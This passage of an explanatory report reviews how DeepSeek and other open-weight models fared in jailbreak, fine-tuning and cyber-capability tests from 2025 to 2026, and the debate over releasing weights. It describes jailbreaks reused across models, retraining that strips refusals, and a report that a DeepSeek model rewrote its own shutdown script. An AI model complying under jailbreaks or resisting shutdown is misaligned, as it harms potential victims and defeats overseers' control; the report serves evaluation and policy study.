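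These rates can't show that one DeepSeek model was safer than another, or that one tester was more skilled. The requests ranged from weapons to mild profanity. Cisco's program could try again after a failure, while Qualys seems to have counted every attempt. Each group also used its own judge and its own standard for what counts as harmful.

Comparisons within a single test are more useful because each model gets the same requests and the same judge. They can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of both models' answers. If the judge errs towards "harmful" on one model and "harmless" on the other, the reported success rates can be 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

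In the o3-mini test, the researchers checked the answers that GPT-3.5 had rated unsafe. They agreed with the rating on 148 of 161 answers for DeepSeek's model but only 13 of 20 for o3-mini. Without that check, o3-mini would have looked less safe than it was. They did not check the answers rated safe, so any unsafe answers among them were not counted.

### The exposed database, Chinese law and the bans

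News coverage often mixed these jailbreaks with concerns about the security of DeepSeek's own computers and its handling of personal data. Axios covered Unit 42, Enkrypt AI and an exposed database in one article, and claimed that DeepSeek's models could be "more susceptible to cyberattacks". But a user who gets a chatbot to write malware is not carrying out a cyberattack on the chatbot or its other users.

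On 29 January, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that it had found, within minutes of looking, a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open and fully control without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz got in touch. The exposure was a serious lapse, but it is not evidence of what R1 will refuse.

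DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores user data in China, where, as Bachwani notes, the authorities can demand access without the user's consent. Bachwani adds that this mainly affects people who use DeepSeek's hosted service, since a company that runs the model on its own computers keeps its own data. Running the model this way would also have avoided the database leak, but it does not strengthen weak guardrails, and it removes any content filter that DeepSeek's service may have had.

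The early bans were mostly about data and national origin:

- The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage", as Meyer (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, reported.
- Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on 30 January after DeepSeek gave what it called "completely insufficient" answers about the personal data it collected. In 2023 it had temporarily banned ChatGPT as well.
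- Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices together with RedNote, a Chinese social media app, which suggests that the concern was Chinese apps in general.
- Japanese municipalities and companies barred it from work use because it stores data in China, according to The Japan News.

Jailbreaks were not among the reported reasons for any of these decisions. The Navy's wording is vague enough to cover them, but it issued its warning before Unit 42 or Cisco published its test results.

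### Replies and commercial interests

The most common reply to the tests was that American models could be jailbroken too. Cisco's results support this, as readers pointed out under its post. The CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a public warning dated the same day as Unit 42's article, describes a jailbreak of OpenAI's main model at the time. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that KELA's old jailbreaks also worked on a new Qwen model from Alibaba. Axios answered that ChatGPT and Claude had become harder to jailbreak. The tests support this for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much less for GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 is a clear counterexample.

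Most of the testers also sold AI security products or services. Cisco's post recommends third-party guardrails and mentions its AI Defense product, KELA and Qualys both offered free trials of their testing software, and Enkrypt AI sells the kind of protection it said R1 needed. Palo Alto Networks had promoted its own products in much the same way. There is no sign that any of them invented results, but their commercial interest shows in what they chose to stress, such as Enkrypt AI's comparisons and Qualys's use of "flagship" for an 8-billion-parameter model.

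The groups without such products also found DeepSeek's models weaker, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole finding. Their tests had other limits. Arrieta's team was part of OpenAI's early-access testing programme, and it compared a filtered service with an unfiltered model. FAR.AI's "somewhat less robust" is probably the fairest short description of R1 from those weeks, though it understates the gap between R1 and o1-preview.

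DeepSeek did not respond to Axios or Fortune, and Schechner could not reach it for the Wall Street Journal. He noted that it was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, which included a pledge to test their models. DeepSeek did act on reports about its own systems, closing the database and fixing a flaw that had let researchers extract its chatbot's hidden instructions.

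## Later measurements and the argument over open weights, 2025 to 2026

The tests of early 2025 did not settle how much weaker R1 was than its rivals or whether its training was to blame. Some of the best evidence on both questions came from DeepSeek itself in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper with a long safety report.

### DeepSeek's own test of R1

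DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They asked the models these questions directly, then combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak instructions. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its classifications matched people's on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers tested R1 and V3 with and without the content filter that DeepSeek runs on its own services.

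| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that R1 became "relatively unsafe" without its filter. The phrase is DeepSeek's own, but it understates the result. DeepSeek used it about direct questions and put GPT-4o in the same class. Under jailbreaks, R1 was far less safe than GPT-4o, so DeepSeek's conclusion that the two are about equally safe holds only when nobody is trying to jailbreak them.

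The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies used, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 is a little unfair. The comparison with V3, which shares R1's base model, avoids this problem because DeepSeek ran the same jailbreaks on both models without a filter. Cisco's test lacked this comparison. R1 did far worse than V3, so something in its later training probably weakened it, as Cisco had suspected. The result can't show which training stage was responsible.

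Some of the gap may come from R1's chain of thought rather than its final answers. On HarmBench, unfiltered R1 scored 35% for safety with its chain of thought visible and 58% with it hidden, compared with 67% for V3. The visible chain of thought may have affected the jailbreak figures too. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025), an academic evaluation, also rated R1 riskier than V3 and pointed to its exposed reasoning. It found DeepSeek's language models robust to direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks.

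DeepSeek's filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, V3 reviews the exchange against a set of safety standards and decides whether to retract it. The filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks by about 95%, close to the effect Unit 42 had measured for filters in its Bad Likert Judge study. But it also raised the share of direct questions that R1 refused from 6% to 27%.

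A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the 4.3% figure suggests. DeepSeek tested ready-made jailbreak text attached to a harmful question, whereas a multi-turn jailbreak such as Crescendo starts with innocent messages that may contain none of the filter's keywords. KELA and the Wall Street Journal also obtained harmful material from DeepSeek's own services in January 2025, so the filter at that time was either weaker or avoidable.

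### The US government's 94%

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST that tests AI models, reported a similar result for R1-0528, an updated R1. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, ahead of the original R1 and V3.1.

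The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the companies' own services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three. CAISI must have used those through a hosted service, possibly with filters, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% may reflect filters rather than guardrails.

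The evaluation also had a declared political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

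Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the CAISI report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the dispute. He objected that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, had used private benchmarks that others could not check, and had conflated sending data to DeepSeek's servers with running its weights locally. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to less spending on safety training.

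The complaint about missing models is partly right. CAISI included one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford called "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without giving figures. It left out Llama, which would have been a more awkward comparison because it had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Private benchmarks make results harder to check, but they also stop developers from training on the questions.

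None of this gives much reason to doubt the 94% figure. DeepSeek, which had no motive to exaggerate R1's weakness, had measured 86% for the unfiltered R1 in its own test.

### An old jailbreak on V4-Pro

DeepSeek's next generation of models was no better at resisting jailbreaks. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the nonprofit FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but under three jailbreaks it complied between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

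The most successful of the three jailbreaks, at 100%, had already been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro unchanged and took the testers about 15 minutes. The other two succeeded 99.6% of the time and took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

This is stronger evidence than Unit 42's January 2025 article because it includes a baseline and success rates. It still lacks a comparison model, and the number of requests isn't given, though a rate of 99.6% suggests at least a couple of hundred attempts. It also shows that a perfect baseline can mean little, since anyone who tested V4-Pro only with direct requests would have thought it extremely safe.

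Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, through which developers reach its hosted models. Either DeepSeek's filter didn't cover the API or the jailbreaks got past it. DeepSeek could have blocked an already public jailbreak on its own servers, much as OpenAI had patched the old jailbreaks that KELA tried on R1.

### GLM-5.2 and the latest tests of DeepSeek

In July 2026 CAISI reported a better result for another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the one that worked best. Even with the best jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI called the model "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks and potentially more robust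 than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers with no filters. This favoured the American models, which makes GLM-5.2's result more impressive. But the test used only 30 requests, so a model that complied with three of them could plausibly have a true compliance rate anywhere from 2% to 27%. The testers also used only public jailbreaks for this part, and an attacker who spent an hour adapting one to GLM-5.2 might do better.

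GLM-5.2 did worse on other kinds of request. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI also gave it ten tasks, none openly malicious, that involved writing working exploits for known software flaws, and it never refused. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, so refusals would have hindered them, but an attacker would not have needed a jailbreak.

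This may explain why hackers took a different view. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who had seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. These discussions are weak evidence about success rates, but they do suggest that people with some practice were getting the help they wanted.

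The newest tests of DeepSeek's models cover behaviour other than jailbreaks, including resistance to shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a test by the group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. This is another case in which filtering made a large difference to the model's behaviour.

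### What anyone with the weights can do

Being open-weight doesn't by itself make a model easy to jailbreak. GLM-5.2 and V3 both show this. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, V3 without any filter gave unsafe answers only slightly more often than GPT-4o. CAISI's 8% figure also supports this. If it is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything.

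However, someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the guardrail filter, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. CAISI warned that users can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards by hosting it themselves, however well it resists jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek acknowledged in its safety report that further training could compromise R1's protections.

FAR.AI had measured the effect of such retraining in February 2025. Murphy and colleagues retrained the larger distilled version of R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before retraining, the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four models scored above 80% and rarely refused.

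OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of three of those models private but let customers retrain them through a paid service, and their restrictions on training data didn't prevent the attack. So the risk comes from letting people retrain a model, which every open-weight release does and some closed services do too.

One retrained version of the distilled model scored 93% for harmfulness, but its reasoning had disappeared and the quality of its answers had dropped sharply. The researchers therefore read answers from the version they reported to check that the answers were detailed.

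Unlike the developer of an open model, a company that hosts a closed model can inspect the outputs of retrained versions, close accounts or withdraw the retraining service. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have protected the closed models against their attack, and criticised the companies for not having one.

DeepSeek can release a safer model, and companies that host the old one can add filters, but as Struppek and colleagues noted, nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working on it.

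### The case for open weights and the case for limits

Hartford makes the strongest case for open weights. A company that runs a model itself sends no data to DeepSeek, OpenAI or anyone else. It can examine the model, retrain it and put its own filter on prompts and answers. He argues that companies should add their own filter whatever model they use, and shouldn't rely on any model's guardrail. Open weights also let researchers without a large budget study and build on a strong model.

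The privacy argument is sound, at least for those with the hardware to run the models. The argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny is also better than its critics tend to admit, and the tests of DeepSeek's models are good evidence for it. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without the developers' permission or a filter that might hide a weak guardrail. It couldn't have done that with a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

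Hartford goes too far when he claims that local weights are more secure than any cloud service, "period". Running the model locally does not protect the target of a phishing campaign that someone else writes with the same model, and a criminal will not install a filter voluntarily.

Murphy and colleagues argue for limits on releasing models, because developers can't recall a model once they have released it. Security also often favors the attacker, who needs to find only one hole, while a defender has to close them all. They say developers should therefore assume that someone will remove the refusals, and judge a release by what the model could do for a malicious user at its full ability. They want society to agree in advance on a level of risk that no release may exceed, before any model reaches it. They apply the same rule to closed models that customers can retrain.

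This argument depends very little on jailbreak rates. A 94% failure rate on jailbreak tests matters little if the model can't do much harm at full ability, and an 8% rate doesn't make a dangerous model safe once people can retrain it. Murphy and colleagues conceded that the evidence of harm in early 2025 was mixed. They described a transition period in which models could contribute to harm but were not yet very different from older means of causing it.

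### How far open models trail

The case for limits therefore gets stronger as open models improve. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind closed models.

Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen and about eight months behind on CAISI's own, some of which were not public.

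A shorter gap gives defenders less time. When a closed model learns to find and exploit software flaws, its developer can restrict who uses it for that, and software makers can use it to find and fix the flaws first. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a chance to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February, a gap of about four months.

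Models' abilities have also changed since Unit 42 asked a DeepSeek model for a keylogger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British and American institutes had the model attack a simulated company network. The task had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

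Kimi K3 was still well short of the best closed models. On 41 software flaws, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models with their filters off achieved it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited this result to suggest that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat. It was responding in part to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had warned in August 2026 that open models with strong cyber skills would speed up attacks. OpenAI competes with those models, but Z.ai had also thought the risk serious enough to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

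### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a policy on the risks of its models on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) that DeepSeek will keep releasing open weights because it thinks this helps research, transparency and society's defences. But it will now approve the release of weights separately from the launch of a hosted service. It will test every model it plans to release openly, with no service filters in place during the tests, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

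The policy sorts models into three levels in each area. A model less capable than the best existing open-weight model needs only to pass the ordinary safety assessment. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis and an ethics committee's approval. DeepSeek will release the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

Testing without filters is an improvement because it matches what people download. It is still a milder test than the one Murphy and colleagues called for, in which developers also assess the model with its refusals trained away. The lowest level also expands whenever any company releases a stronger open model, so DeepSeek can then release a more capable model than before with only the ordinary assessment. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available.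 This is plausible for a single release, but if every developer followed the same rule, the first to release a stronger model would loosen the rule for all the others.

DeepSeek will also judge itself, because the committee's members come from its own management, safety, legal and product teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubted whether companies would keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.
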